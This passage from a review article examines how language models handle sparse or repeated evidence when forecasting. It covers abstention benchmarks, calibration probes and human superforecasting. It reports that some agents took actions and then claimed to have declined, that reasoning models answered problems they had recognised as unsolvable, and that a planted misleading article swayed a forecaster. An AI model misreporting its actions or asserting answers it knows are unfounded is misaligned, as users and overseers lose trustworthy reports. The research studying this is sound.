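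In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) gave models 2,976 problems of this kind, each with three reports from each of two sources. The prompt explained which reports shared a source and how closely their errors were related. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol did not double count at all, and came within 0.1 percentage points of the exact answer in all but one or two problems.

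Other models gave repeated reports too much weight. When three agreeing reports from one source were pure repeats, they should have counted as one. Claude Haiku 5.5 weighted them like 2.9 independent reports, Qwen2.5-32B like 3.4 and Gemma 3 27B like 5.5. In the example above, those weights would give probabilities of about 86%, 89% and 97%, where the right answer is 65%. GPT-6 Luna made a different mistake and stayed too close to its starting probability.

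Opus and Sol were also the only two models in the experiment run with reasoning switched on, so their advantage may come partly from working the problem out first. Writing out the counts had a similar effect in the coin-toss experiment by Li, Wu and colleagues. The prompt also gave Opus and Sol all the information they needed for the calculation, whereas news articles rarely state who copied whom. The result therefore shows that these models can discount repeated evidence when they are told about the repetition, but not that they would detect it themselves.

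Developers could tell a model to count each source only once, but this can make its answers less accurate. Shao and colleagues tested an instruction to use only the earliest report from each source. With this instruction, Haiku's mean squared distance from the exact answer fell from 0.031 to 0.001 when the other reports were pure repeats, but rose from 0.014 to 0.043 when the reports were independent, because Haiku discarded good evidence. Opus and Sol, which had needed no help, followed the instruction exactly and did worse by 0.044.

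Applying such a rule also means knowing which articles are copies. Metales and colleagues' text-matching software caught 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the 600 versions that three language models had reworded. Checking whether a report names any new people, places or organizations worked much better on the reworded versions, but this check identified only 17% of real articles that derived from the same source.

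## Tests of whether models decline to answer

Abstention is easier to observe than a shift toward the base rate, because a model either gives an answer or doesn't. Researchers test it by mixing ordinary questions with ones that nobody could properly answer from the information given. Some leave out a necessary fact, such as a question about how much of a drug to give a dog that states the dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight. Others rest on a false premise, such as asking what year Canada adopted the euro, or have no known answer. Researchers then count the questions a model answered when it should have declined, as well as those it declined unnecessarily.

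These tests must include answerable questions as well as unanswerable ones. The table shows how four policies would score on unanswerable questions alone, on an equal mix of both kinds, and on matched pairs, where a policy succeeds only if it answers the answerable version correctly and declines to answer the other.

| Policy | Unanswerable only | Equal mix | Matched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always decline | 100% | 50% | 0% |
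| Always answer, correctly where possible | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Toss a coin to decide whether to answer | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Decline 60% of unanswerable questions, answer 80% of the others correctly | 60% | 70% | 48% |

Only the last policy takes any account of the question, yet on unanswerable questions alone it scores 40 points below a system that always declines. (Its 48% assumes that success on one half of a pair is unrelated to success on the other.)

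An unequal mix of answerable and unanswerable questions can also mislead. In *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, Aggarwal set a target of 42 on a truthfulness score before training a model, then found that always declining would have scored 50, because 216 of the 288 test questions were unanswerable. Every unanswerable question also contained the word "will" and none of the answerable ones did, so declining whenever that word appeared would have separated them perfectly.

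### Unknown and outdated answers

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) assembles 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. The questions cover six situations: the answer is unknown, the premise is false, the answer may have changed since the model's training, the answer depends on opinion, the context lacks a needed detail, or the user's intention is unclear. A small language model judged whether each response was an abstention and agreed with human labels 88% of the time. The paper focuses on recall, the share of unanswerable questions that a model declined. Precision, the share of a model's abstentions that were appropriate, was generally high, so needless refusals were not the main problem.

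The 20 models, which included GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, did well only on questions whose answers are unknown. Recall was nearly perfect on the Known Unknowns dataset and close to zero on MediQ, a medical dataset. Model size made almost no difference to average recall, which was about the same for Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters.

Questions with unknown answers most resemble forecasts, so the good results on them are encouraging. Those results also fit Aggarwal's finding that models rarely forecast a price from the question alone. It is harder for a forecaster to recognize that an outcome is unknown when the question comes with plenty of text that looks relevant.

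Questions with outdated answers show why abstention is an awkward standard for forecasts. In one dataset, Kirichenko and colleagues count a question as unanswerable if the correct answer has changed since the model's training ended. A model cannot know which answers have changed. Suppose a model were asked to name the finance ministers of various countries, and 15% of them had left office since its training. If it named the ministers it knew, it would be right 85% of the time, but its recall would be zero. To reach perfect recall, it would have to decline every question, including the 85% it could answer. The best reply would name the minister and add that there is about a 15% chance that someone else now holds the office.

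AbstentionBench's best-known finding is that abstention was an average of 24% lower in two models trained to reason step by step than in the ordinary models they came from. It was lower even on math and science problems, the main subjects of reasoning training, where the reasoning models often invented the missing detail and then solved the problem. Letting one of them reason for longer made its answers more accurate, but its abstention did not improve on one set of incomplete math problems and worsened on another. The models often expressed doubt while reasoning but still gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models failed to decline problems they had recognized as unsolvable.

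Two open-weight models are limited evidence for a claim about reasoning in general, and the results were mixed when the researchers varied how much o1 reasoned. A prompt describing when to decline improved abstention in models with and without reasoning training. The result is best read as a warning about how developers trained reasoning models in early 2025, and newer models should be tested separately.

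### Agents that should have stopped

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, as agents that carry out tasks with software tools. The benchmark has 263 pairs of tasks. The two tasks in each pair differ by a single change to the instructions, tools or data, and the agent should complete one and refuse or ask for clarification on the other. In one pair, the agent has to confirm that a policy document is the approved 2024 version before summarizing it. In the version it should decline, the document is labeled 2024 but the official register gives 2025.

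On average, the models correctly handled 80.6% of the tasks they should have completed and 59.1% of those they should have declined. They got both tasks in a pair right 45.7% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on this measure, at 59.5%. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.4% but was much more cautious. It correctly handled 79.0% of the tasks it should have declined, compared with 65.4% for Gemini, but completed fewer of the others.

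The 59.1% figure somewhat understates how often the models held back. In about 18% of the runs where an agent should have declined, it didn't take the action but also didn't say it was declining, which the scoring counts as a failure. That is reasonable for an assistant, because the user learns nothing from a silent stop, but stopping silently is much less harmful than going ahead. In another 2.6% of runs, the agent took the action and then claimed to have declined.

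Liu and colleagues tested 17 models and report that missing information is about 1.5 times as hard to detect as a missing or broken tool.

| Reason to decline | Both halves of the pair right |
|---|---|
| The agent lacks a tool it needs | 67% |
| A tool fails during the task | 56% |
| A risk emerges during the task | 55% |
| The request lacks a needed detail | 51% |
| The request is ambiguous | 39% |
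| The action has high stakes | 36% |
| The instructions contradict each other | 33% |
| The evidence conflicts | 28% |

The factor of 1.5 comes from comparing the two tool categories with a group that combines missing details, ambiguous requests and conflicting evidence. Agents handled a plainly missing detail almost as well as a broken tool, but did much worse when sources disagreed. Confidence also responded poorly to conflicting evidence in the medical experiment described earlier. A forecaster may therefore be more likely to notice that it has no report about a minister than that its two reports contradict each other.

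In 74% of the failures where the reason to stop appeared only during the task, the agent had already received that information from a tool and carried on. A model that completed one half of a pair was, if anything, slightly less likely to decline the other half correctly. Across generations, the Claude models improved at declining by 13 percentage points and the Gemini models by 22, while the GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at completing tasks and worse at declining them.

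### Guessing at facts

AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge run by the company Artificial Analysis, has results for the most recent models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original set of 6,000 questions on law, health, business, software and other fields. In one, the model must give the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The models cannot search, and the prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong. Another model grades each response as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted.

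The company's "hallucination rate" covers only the questions that a model did not get right:

hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted).

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra gave a wrong answer to 59% of the questions it did not answer correctly, and a partial answer or none to the rest. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

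The overall score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, so an error subtracts as much as a correct answer adds. Which model scores highest depends on the size of this penalty, and the table also shows the scores with a penalty nine times as large. Some of the table's figures are approximate because they were calculated from the company's rounded scores and rates.

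| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Score if an error costs 1 | Score if an error costs 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 48 | −91 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 54 | 16 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 46 | 29 |

Opus would be the best of the three if errors carried no penalty. Carbon leads when an error cancels out a right answer, and Argon leads when the penalty for errors is very large.

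A low hallucination rate does not by itself show that a model is better at recognizing what it doesn't know. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model faces 100 questions. It has a 95% chance of being right on 50 of them, 60% on another 30, and 10% on the last 20. If it answers whenever its chance is above 50%, it will average 65.5 right answers and 14.5 wrong ones, for a hallucination rate of 42% and a score of 51. If it answers only the 50 easiest, the rate drops to 5% and the score to 45. Both results come from the same knowledge and calibration, with different thresholds for answering. The instruction to answer only if "confident" doesn't specify a threshold, so different thresholds may explain some of the gap between Opus and Argon.

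Leading models can still guess often. More knowledge raises the number of right answers, but the hallucination rate depends on what the model does with the remaining questions. GPT-6.2 Astra ranks second in overall capability and in the percentage of questions it gets right, yet it guesses more than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, which had a hallucination rate of 50%. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, 1%, on an earlier Artificial Analysis leaderboard. A model can get a rate that low by declining nearly every question it can't answer correctly, even if it can answer very few.

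Developers can change this behavior considerably between models. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's rate on the original questions fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. Google's rate was 88% for Gemini 3 Pro, according to *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro*. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports a rate of 15% for Argon, which answered 5 percentage points fewer questions correctly than Gemini 3.1 Pro. Argon's later rate of 4% comes from a revised test, for which Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, so only results from the same version of the test are comparable.

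Scores have also risen a great deal. In November 2025, a system that declined every question would have scored 0 and ranked fourth among 36 models. By late October 2026, the leading score on the revised questions was 54.

### When a forecaster should decline

These results matter to forecasting partly because forecasters use facts from memory as evidence. If a search about the finance minister finds nothing, a model may still rely on what it recalls about the coalition's majority or the date of the last reshuffle. A wrong guess about those facts can move its forecast as much as a real report would.

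Declining a forecast is different from declining a factual question. A model that doesn't know the heating value of coal coke can't give a useful answer, but a forecaster with no articles about the minister can still give the base rate of 15%. If the forecaster declines, a user who needs a probability has to come up with one, and a user who settles on 50% will do much worse than the base rate.

Usually the best response is to give the base rate and say where it comes from, as in "15%, which is the usual rate; I found no recent reports." AbstentionBench would count this as an abstention because its definition includes answers that express uncertainty or include caveats. ForecastBench would record only the 15% forecast. A model's measured tendency to abstain therefore depends on the benchmark, even when its replies are the same.

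Declining is still sometimes better, for example when there is no usable base rate. If a military government took power last week, the forecaster could compare its finance minister with all finance ministers or only with those appointed after coups. If those comparisons gave 5% and 60%, any single number would hide the disagreement. The forecaster should either give both figures or decline to choose between them.

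A question can also be ill-defined. "Will the finance minister come under pressure this spring?" has no agreed test for a "yes", so nobody could score a probability for it. The forecaster should ask what would count as pressure. AgentAbstain treats such a request for clarification as correct, but the models it tested did poorly on ambiguous requests.

A forecaster should also decline if the reader is likely to trust the number too much. A bank that thinks a 15% forecast reflects a careful reading of the local press may not phone its contact in the capital, even though the call could be far more useful than the forecast. A clear explanation next to the number would solve this problem, but explanations often get lost when someone copies forecasts into a spreadsheet or passes them to another program.

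The same loss can happen inside a forecasting system that takes the median of three runs. Suppose one run finds a decisive article and forecasts 78%, while the other two find nothing and give the base rate of 15%. The median is 15%, so the system ignores the only run with any evidence. If the other two had declined to answer, the system would have forecast 78%. Giving 15% was sensible for a run without any evidence, but the system should not have treated it as evidence against the article.

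An abstention is more useful when it includes a reason, because the reader or the rest of the system can then look for what is missing. In *EARS*, Xie, Lu and colleagues (2026) at the e-commerce company Shopify trained small specialist models to explain why they were declining, and the share of correct responses rose from 68.5% to 78.9%.

### Giving forecasters an option to pass

To decline one of Aggarwal's price questions, a model had to call the outcome "genuinely unpredictable", which it could not honestly do if it only lacked a few reports. In pilot runs, including an explicit "unknowable" option was enough to suppress the effect of the panels. FutureEval's bots can skip questions, but its ranking gives them little reason to.

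A fixed score for passing would not solve the problem, because it would reward extreme probabilities whether or not any evidence supported them. A calibrated forecaster that gives probability p expects a Brier score of p(1 − p). If a pass scored 0.1275, the forecaster should pass whenever its probability was between 15% and 85%. It would then pass on a close election even after reading every poll, but would answer a question it had not researched if the base rate was 2%.

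It would be better to score a pass as if the forecaster had given the base rate m, and to charge a small fee for any other forecast. It follows from the Brier formula given earlier that a calibrated forecast of p improves on the base rate by an expected

(p − m)².

With a fee of 0.01, the forecaster should answer only if its evidence has moved its forecast more than 10 percentage points from the base rate. On the finance minister question, it should pass after an uninformative search, but answer if a rumor has raised the forecast to 26%, and certainly if the forecast has reached 78%.

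This rule requires a known base rate. It also doesn't distinguish a forecaster with no evidence from one with plenty of evidence that happens to support the base rate, because both should pass. Researchers could separate the two cases by running the same questions with and without their articles. A forecaster that recognizes thin evidence should pass more often without the articles, and its remaining forecasts should still be accurate enough to earn back the fee.

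## Uncertainty inside the model that its stated probability leaves out

A model whose 90% forecasts come true only 60% of the time may be overconfident because it lacks any information that separates its well-founded forecasts from its guesses, or because its internal activity contains that information but its stated probability doesn't reflect it. If the information is there, developers can read it out directly or train the model to include it in its stated probability. Otherwise, the model needs new input, such as more articles or a record of its past errors.

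Experiments on factual questions mostly support the second explanation, at least for small and medium-sized models. There is less evidence on forecasts, and it is more mixed.

### Probes and answer spread

As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents every word or part of a word as a list of several thousand numbers. A probe is a small classifier that reads these numbers and predicts something about the model, in this case whether its answer will be right. To build one, researchers run the model on thousands of questions, record the numbers h at a chosen point, and label each answer right or wrong. In the simplest kind of probe, they then choose weights w and a constant b so that

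p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b)))

matches the labels as closely as possible. The model itself does not change.

Researchers usually measure a probe's discrimination by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the answers. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 means every right answer scores higher than every wrong one.

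A successful probe shows that the information is present in the model, but not that the model uses it. The probe may also be detecting something simple that anyone could learn from the text, such as the topic of the question.

Measuring the spread of answers doesn't require access to the model's internals. Researchers ask the same question several times with some randomness, group the answers by meaning, and calculate the entropy

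H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. If ten answers all name the same stadium, H is 0. If they split evenly between two stadiums it is 0.69, and if all ten differ it is 2.30. This works better for open questions than for yes-or-no forecasts. A forecaster with no articles about the finance minister might answer "the minister will stay" ten times out of ten because the base rate favors it. The spread would be zero even though the evidence is thin.

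### Earlier experiments

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained models with up to 52 billion parameters to predict whether they would answer a question correctly. The largest model estimated an 18% chance that it knew which state's rodeo hall of fame was founded in 2013. Its estimate rose to 78% when the researchers added a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame. The training had used only questions without supporting material, so the model had not learned from examples to adjust its estimate when given evidence.

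The models' predictions of whether they would answer correctly were often badly calibrated on new kinds of task. They also partly measured how hard a question was for any model. Kadavath and colleagues checked this with two models trained on different text, using questions that only one of the two could answer. Each model's predicted chance of answering correctly was only 5 to 7 percentage points higher on the questions it could answer than on those only the other could.

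In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) tested the version of answer spread that groups answers by meaning. Its AUROC for detecting wrong answers averaged 0.790 over 30 combinations of models and tasks, compared with 0.687 for a classifier that used the model's internal state. This measure can't detect an error that the model makes every time, such as a falsehood learned in training.

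Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, tried to separate epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge, from aleatoric uncertainty, which is inherent in what is being predicted. The text "Vänern is the largest lake in" has essentially one correct continuation, while "Vänern is" has many reasonable ones. When a small model was unsure of the next word but a much larger model was confident, the researchers counted the small model's uncertainty as epistemic. Probes on the small model predicted the larger model's confidence with an AUROC above 0.9, and above 0.8 when moved from Wikipedia articles to computer code. The method treats the larger model as a stand-in for the truth, but the larger model may lack the same knowledge. This is a bigger problem for forecasts, because no model can look up what will happen.

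### Probing a forecaster

In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) applied both methods to forecasting. They work at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and Eternis, which developed the main forecasters they tested. The smaller one, Eternis-Forecaster 8B, is the open-weight model Qwen3-8B with extra training in forecasting. It answers open questions, such as which stadium will host a soccer match, and gives a probability that its answer is right. Most prompts include news articles, usually five.

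The model was right 86% to 94% of the time when the articles contained the answer, and 26% to 33% of the time when they didn't. Its overall accuracy was about 37%, though its stated confidence averaged about 50%. That accuracy implies that about one question in eight had its answer in the articles.

Sarfati and colleagues also varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's output is. As they raised it, the share of answers that agreed with the most common one fell from 66% to 30%, but stated confidence stayed near 50%. Accuracy also stayed near 37% until the highest settings. The extra disagreement came from the temperature and not from any loss of evidence, so there was little reason for stated confidence to fall. They see the steady confidence as part of the calibration problem, but the problem was the gap of about 13 points between confidence and accuracy, which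 was there at every setting.

They then trained probes on right and wrong forecasts, and did the same for two general-purpose models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air.

| Model | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, probe | Calibration error, stated confidence | Calibration error, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.758 | 0.756 | 0.093 | 0.044 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.669 | 0.768 | 0.287 | 0.054 |
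| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.691 | 0.783 | 0.255 | 0.102 |

The probe halved the calibration error of Eternis-Forecaster but was no better than the model's stated confidence at telling right forecasts from wrong ones. Anyone with a record of the model's forecasts and their outcomes could improve its calibration without looking inside it. Answers that the model rated 93% likely were right 70% of the time, and those it rated 75% likely were right 44% of the time. A user could replace 93% with 70% and 75% with 44% without changing the ranking. The probe was trained on the outcomes of a large set of questions, so it had in effect already made this correction. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the model contained any information missing from its stated confidence.

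A fairer comparison would first correct the stated confidence using the same training outcomes. Sarfati and colleagues made this correction only for math problems. In a model trained for calibrated confidence, the corrected figures had a slightly smaller calibration error than the probe (0.125 against 0.143), but the probe still ranked answers better.

The results for the GLM models are stronger evidence of unreported information, because their probes also ranked forecasts better. Part of that advantage could come from draft answers or probabilities in the reasoning text, which the probes also read. After those cases were removed, the probe's AUROC was still 0.11 higher for GLM-4.5-Air, with a 95% interval of 0.07 to 0.15. For GLM-4.7-Flash, the difference was 0.055 and could be chance. Eternis-Forecaster may already have learned in training to include this information in its stated confidence,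 which would explain why its probe did not improve the ranking.

The probe for Eternis-Forecaster was less reliable on unfamiliar questions. On questions from Al Jazeera's news coverage, its calibration error was 0.140, lower than that of stated confidence on the same questions (0.178) but higher than that of stated confidence on the original test. On sports questions with no articles, the error was 0.064 for the probe and 0.089 for stated confidence. Stated confidence was therefore about as well calibrated without articles as with them, although the topics were too different for a clean comparison.

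### Removing one article at a time

Sarfati and colleagues tested whether the model's written reasoning reveals which evidence matters by removing one article at a time from 354 questions, which gave 1,303 cases. They averaged the stated probability over three runs for each version of a prompt. They also compared the reasoning texts, allowing for how much they vary between runs of the same prompt.

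The forecast moved by more than 5 percentage points in 460 cases. In 107 of these (23%), the reasoning text changed no more than it would between two runs with identical articles. Someone who read only the reasoning in those 107 cases would not have learned that the forecast depended on the missing article.

Some of the 107 cases are probably due to chance. Lu and Zhang's forecaster differed by an average of 6 points between identical runs. If Eternis-Forecaster varies as much, chance alone would move an average of three runs by more than 5 points in about a quarter of cases. The researchers observed such movements in 35%. When a forecast moved only by chance, the article had no influence that could appear in the reasoning. The probe's estimate moved in the same direction as the forecast in 79% of the 107 cases. This is some evidence of a real change inside the model, but random differences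 between runs could affect both measures.

The reasoning disclosed the influence of added evidence much more often. The researchers inserted one misleading article, written by another model, into the prompts for 489 questions. The forecaster adopted the false evidence and cited it on 81% of them, and adopted it without mentioning it on only 2.5%. Some change in the forecasts was reasonable, since nothing in the prompts indicated that the article was false. But Sarfati and colleagues found that the model treated any plausible article as strong evidence, whatever its quality. A forecaster that does this is likely to be overconfident whenever its search finds only one weak report.

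### Forecasts made before any reasoning

Sarfati and colleagues used the larger Eternis-Forecaster 32B to measure how much of a forecast is settled before the model reasons. They inserted an empty reasoning section after the prompt, which forced the model to answer at once. On 67% of the main test questions, its immediate answer matched the one it most often reached after full reasoning. Its stated confidence was nearly the same, with a rank correlation of 0.90 between the two conditions. When the immediate answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it only 4% of the time.

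The immediate response also gives probabilities for several candidate answers. The researchers calculated the entropy of the eight most likely answers and used it to sort the 302 test questions into thirds.

| Spread of candidate answers | Right when answering at once | Right after reasoning | Answer present in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 54% | 56% | 16% |
| Middle | 35% | 39% | not given |
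| High | 9% | 13% | 5% |

The spread is a useful warning because it predicted a large difference in accuracy before the model wrote any reasoning. Missing articles explain only part of that difference, since 84% of the prompts lacked the answer even in the low-spread third. If the model was right 90% of the time when the prompt contained the answer, about the same rate as the smaller version, its accuracy on the other questions would be about 50% in the low-spread third and 9% in the high-spread third.

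Sarfati and colleagues recommend answering at once when the spread is low, reasoning when it is moderate, and searching for more evidence when it is high. When they tested the first part of this plan, a simple rule for skipping the reasoning cut the generated text by 30% to 47% with no measurable loss of accuracy. Their case for treating the moderate and high groups differently is weaker, because reasoning added the same 4 points in both.

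They did not test whether a large spread should trigger a search. A large spread can also come from aleatoric uncertainty, as before a lottery draw, which no search would reduce. A good test would be to run an extra search on the high-spread questions and on an equal number of randomly chosen ones, then compare the gains in accuracy.

### Self-knowledge or self-report

Sarfati and colleagues conclude that overconfidence is "less a failure of self-knowledge than of self-report". The GLM-4.5-Air result supports this. On their main forecaster, though, stated confidence was on the wrong scale but ranked the forecasts as well as the probe did.

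Their experiments could test the conclusion more directly. Accuracy was about 60 points higher when the articles contained the answer, so a model that recognizes thin evidence should also have been about 60 points more confident in those cases. The paper reports only accuracy for these groups, and it doesn't report stated confidence for the thirds in the table above. The researchers also ran every question with all of its articles removed, but they published results only for the removal of single articles.

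Factual questions provide better evidence of a reporting failure. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on trivia questions that Qwen3-14B answered correctly 73% of the time, then tested it on a different set that the model answered correctly 27% of the time. On the second set, the probe's calibration error was 0.014, compared with 0.529 for stated confidence, and its AUROC was 0.913, compared with 0.812. The probe was not trained on any outcomes from that set, so the model's internal activity evidently differed on questions it couldn't answer. When Xi and colleagues trained a model to state the probe's figure, the model's average calibration error on unfamiliar question sets fell from 0.542 to 0.113.

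The probe was much worse at choosing between several answers to the same question, with an AUROC of about 0.65. It mainly identified questions that the model couldn't answer, which is what a forecaster with thin evidence needs. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) also found that probes of a model's internal activity detected errors in its working that its stated confidence did not reflect.

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) traced how Gemma 3 27B produces its stated confidence. The study found that the model evaluates its answer while producing it, stores the result just after the answer, and retrieves it when the prompt asks for a confidence rating. When the researchers transplanted the stored activity from a low-confidence answer into a high-confidence one, stated confidence fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. So the stated number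 draws on an evaluation the model made while answering.

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, located a small set of components in two 3-billion-parameter models that raise stated confidence. Adjusting these components reduced one model's calibration error from 0.492 to 0.111 and the other's from 0.570 to 0.018. The second result is less impressive than it looks, because a model that always stated its average accuracy would have an even lower calibration error. Another setting gave a better Brier score (0.146 against 0.161) despite a larger calibration error (0.063).

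### Errors that look like knowledge

Internal signals can also miss confident mistakes. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) divided the factual errors of two small models into arbitrary guesses about unfamiliar subjects and errors caused by a strong but misleading association, such as giving Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace. In a Llama model, detection methods identified the guesses well, with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.93, but scored only 0.48 to 0.69 on the misleading associations. The internal activity showed whether the model was recalling something about the subject, but not whether what it recalled was true.

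The same weakness could affect forecasts about the finance minister. A probe may detect that the model has almost no information about the politics of an obscure country. But if the minister is famous and resigned last week, the model will have plenty of information about him, and the probe may indicate high confidence even though that information is outdated.

A separate model can warn of a forecaster's likely errors without access to its internals. In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model to correct other models' forecasts on Metaculus and Polymarket questions. The corrector was trained on outcomes and on how much human forecasts varied. It takes only the question and the original forecast as input, and produces a distribution over possible probabilities. Two such distributions can have the same average but different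 widths, so the width can show uncertainty that a single probability leaves out. This width predicted forecasting errors better than the original model's stated confidence did. Because the corrector has no access to the forecaster's internals, the improvement can't come from the forecaster's self-knowledge.

A probe might likewise learn only which kinds of question are hard, without detecting anything specific to the model. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, compared probes with classifiers that read only the question's text. The text classifiers did slightly better on the trivia questions used for training, but the probes did better on other factual subjects, which suggests that they had detected something about the model's own knowledge. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), however, found that internal activity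 early in the reasoning added little to predictions across questions once the comparison included each question's difficulty.

### Larger models

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and found the strongest signal in the largest, Llama 3.3 70B. Their probes worked before the model began its answer, but none of the methods they compared could predict success on a set of math word problems. Reasoning may also make the signal harder to read. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), a linear probe on GPT-OSS-20B had an AUROC of only 0.64 when the model reasoned at high effort, while a more flexible probe reached 0.76.

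*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion). Two of the researchers also worked on the forecasting study, so the studies are not fully independent. On multiple-choice questions that mostly required recall, probes could often predict the model's final answer near the start of its reasoning. On graduate-level science questions, the probes started near chance and improved as the reasoning went on. The finding that a forecast is mostly fixed in advance may therefore not hold for harder questions or for models that make better use of their reasoning. The probes predicted which answer the model would choose, not whether that answer would be right.

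Outside researchers can't repeat the probe experiments on closed models such as Claude and GPT, because they have no access to the models' internal activity. They can still measure how much a model's answers vary by asking it the same question many times. Doing this with and without news articles would show whether a leading forecaster's answers vary more when evidence is missing, and whether its stated confidence also falls.

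## How skilled human forecasters handle sparse evidence

Most of what researchers know about skilled human forecasters comes from tournaments that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for hundreds of events, such as whether Serbia would become an official candidate for European Union membership by the end of 2011. Each year the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, named the top 2% of its forecasters superforecasters and let them work together the next year.

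Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, found that the volunteers' confidence rose at about the same rate as their accuracy as information came in. They were overconfident by only about 3 percentage points, mainly on their most confident forecasts. Time is an imperfect measure of evidence, because many questions get easier as the deadline approaches even if nobody learns anything new. The project had also designed its questions and training to encourage good forecasts, and people outside such a tournament do much worse.

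### Comparison classes and small steps

In *Superforecasting* (2015), Philip Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner write that the best forecasters start an unfamiliar question with a comparison class. Asked whether a particular American family owns a pet, a superforecaster first looks up what share of American households have one (62% in the book) and then adjusts for the family. Most people start with details about the family, such as its house, children and jobs. Superforecasters also split a question into parts that are easier to estimate.

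For the finance minister, a forecaster might put the chance of a resignation or dismissal this quarter at 9%, the chance that the whole government falls at 5%, and the chance of illness or another cause at 1.5%. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.91 × 0.95 × 0.985 = 15%.

This agrees with the base rate used earlier. Splitting the question also limits how far a single fact can move the forecast. If the government has lost its majority and its chance of falling doubles to 10%, the total rises only to 19%.

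Suppose the forecaster then finds two weak pieces of evidence. The minister has canceled a trip to an international meeting, which the forecaster thinks happens before 30% of departures and in 20% of other quarters. The likelihood ratio is 30/20, or 1.5. A local paper also reports that the prime minister is planning a reshuffle, and the forecaster judges such a report twice as likely if the minister is about to leave. Starting from the 15% base rate, the calculation in odds is

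| Step | Odds of leaving | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.18 to 1 | 15% |
| Canceled trip (× 1.5) | 0.26 to 1 | 21% |
| Reshuffle report (× 2) | 0.53 to 1 | 35% |

Multiplying the two ratios assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent. If the newspaper guessed at a reshuffle because of the canceled trip, its report adds little evidence. With a ratio of 1.2 for the report, the final forecast is 24%.

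A forecaster should sometimes revise a forecast even when there is no news. For example, a forecaster might give a minister a 15% chance of leaving office during a quarter. If the risk of departure is constant and the minister is still in office halfway through, the chance of leaving in the remaining half is 1 − √0.85, or about 8%. A forecast left at 15% would then be too high.

Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, studied more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 volunteers and found that people who updated more often were more accurate. *Small Steps to Accuracy* (Atanasov and colleagues, 2020) found that the best forecasters made frequent, small revisions, while weaker ones tended to repeat their first forecast or make rare, large changes. People who took small steps owed their advantage to better first forecasts, which left less to correct. Large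 revisions are sometimes right. For example, a forecaster estimating the chance that a minister will resign should go straight to nearly 100% on learning that the minister has resigned.

The evidence that people can learn some of these habits is better, because the project randomly assigned volunteers to training. *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (Chang et al., 2016) reports the results. The tutorial took less than an hour and covered comparison classes, averaging several estimates and avoiding common biases. In each of the four years, trained volunteers' Brier scores were 6% to 11% better than those of untrained volunteers, which would lower a score of 0.200 to between 0.178 and 0.188. The effect is modest, but large for such a short tutorial. Because volunteers received the advice as a package, the trial can't show how much of the improvement came from using comparison classes.

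### Striking evidence and plentiful evidence

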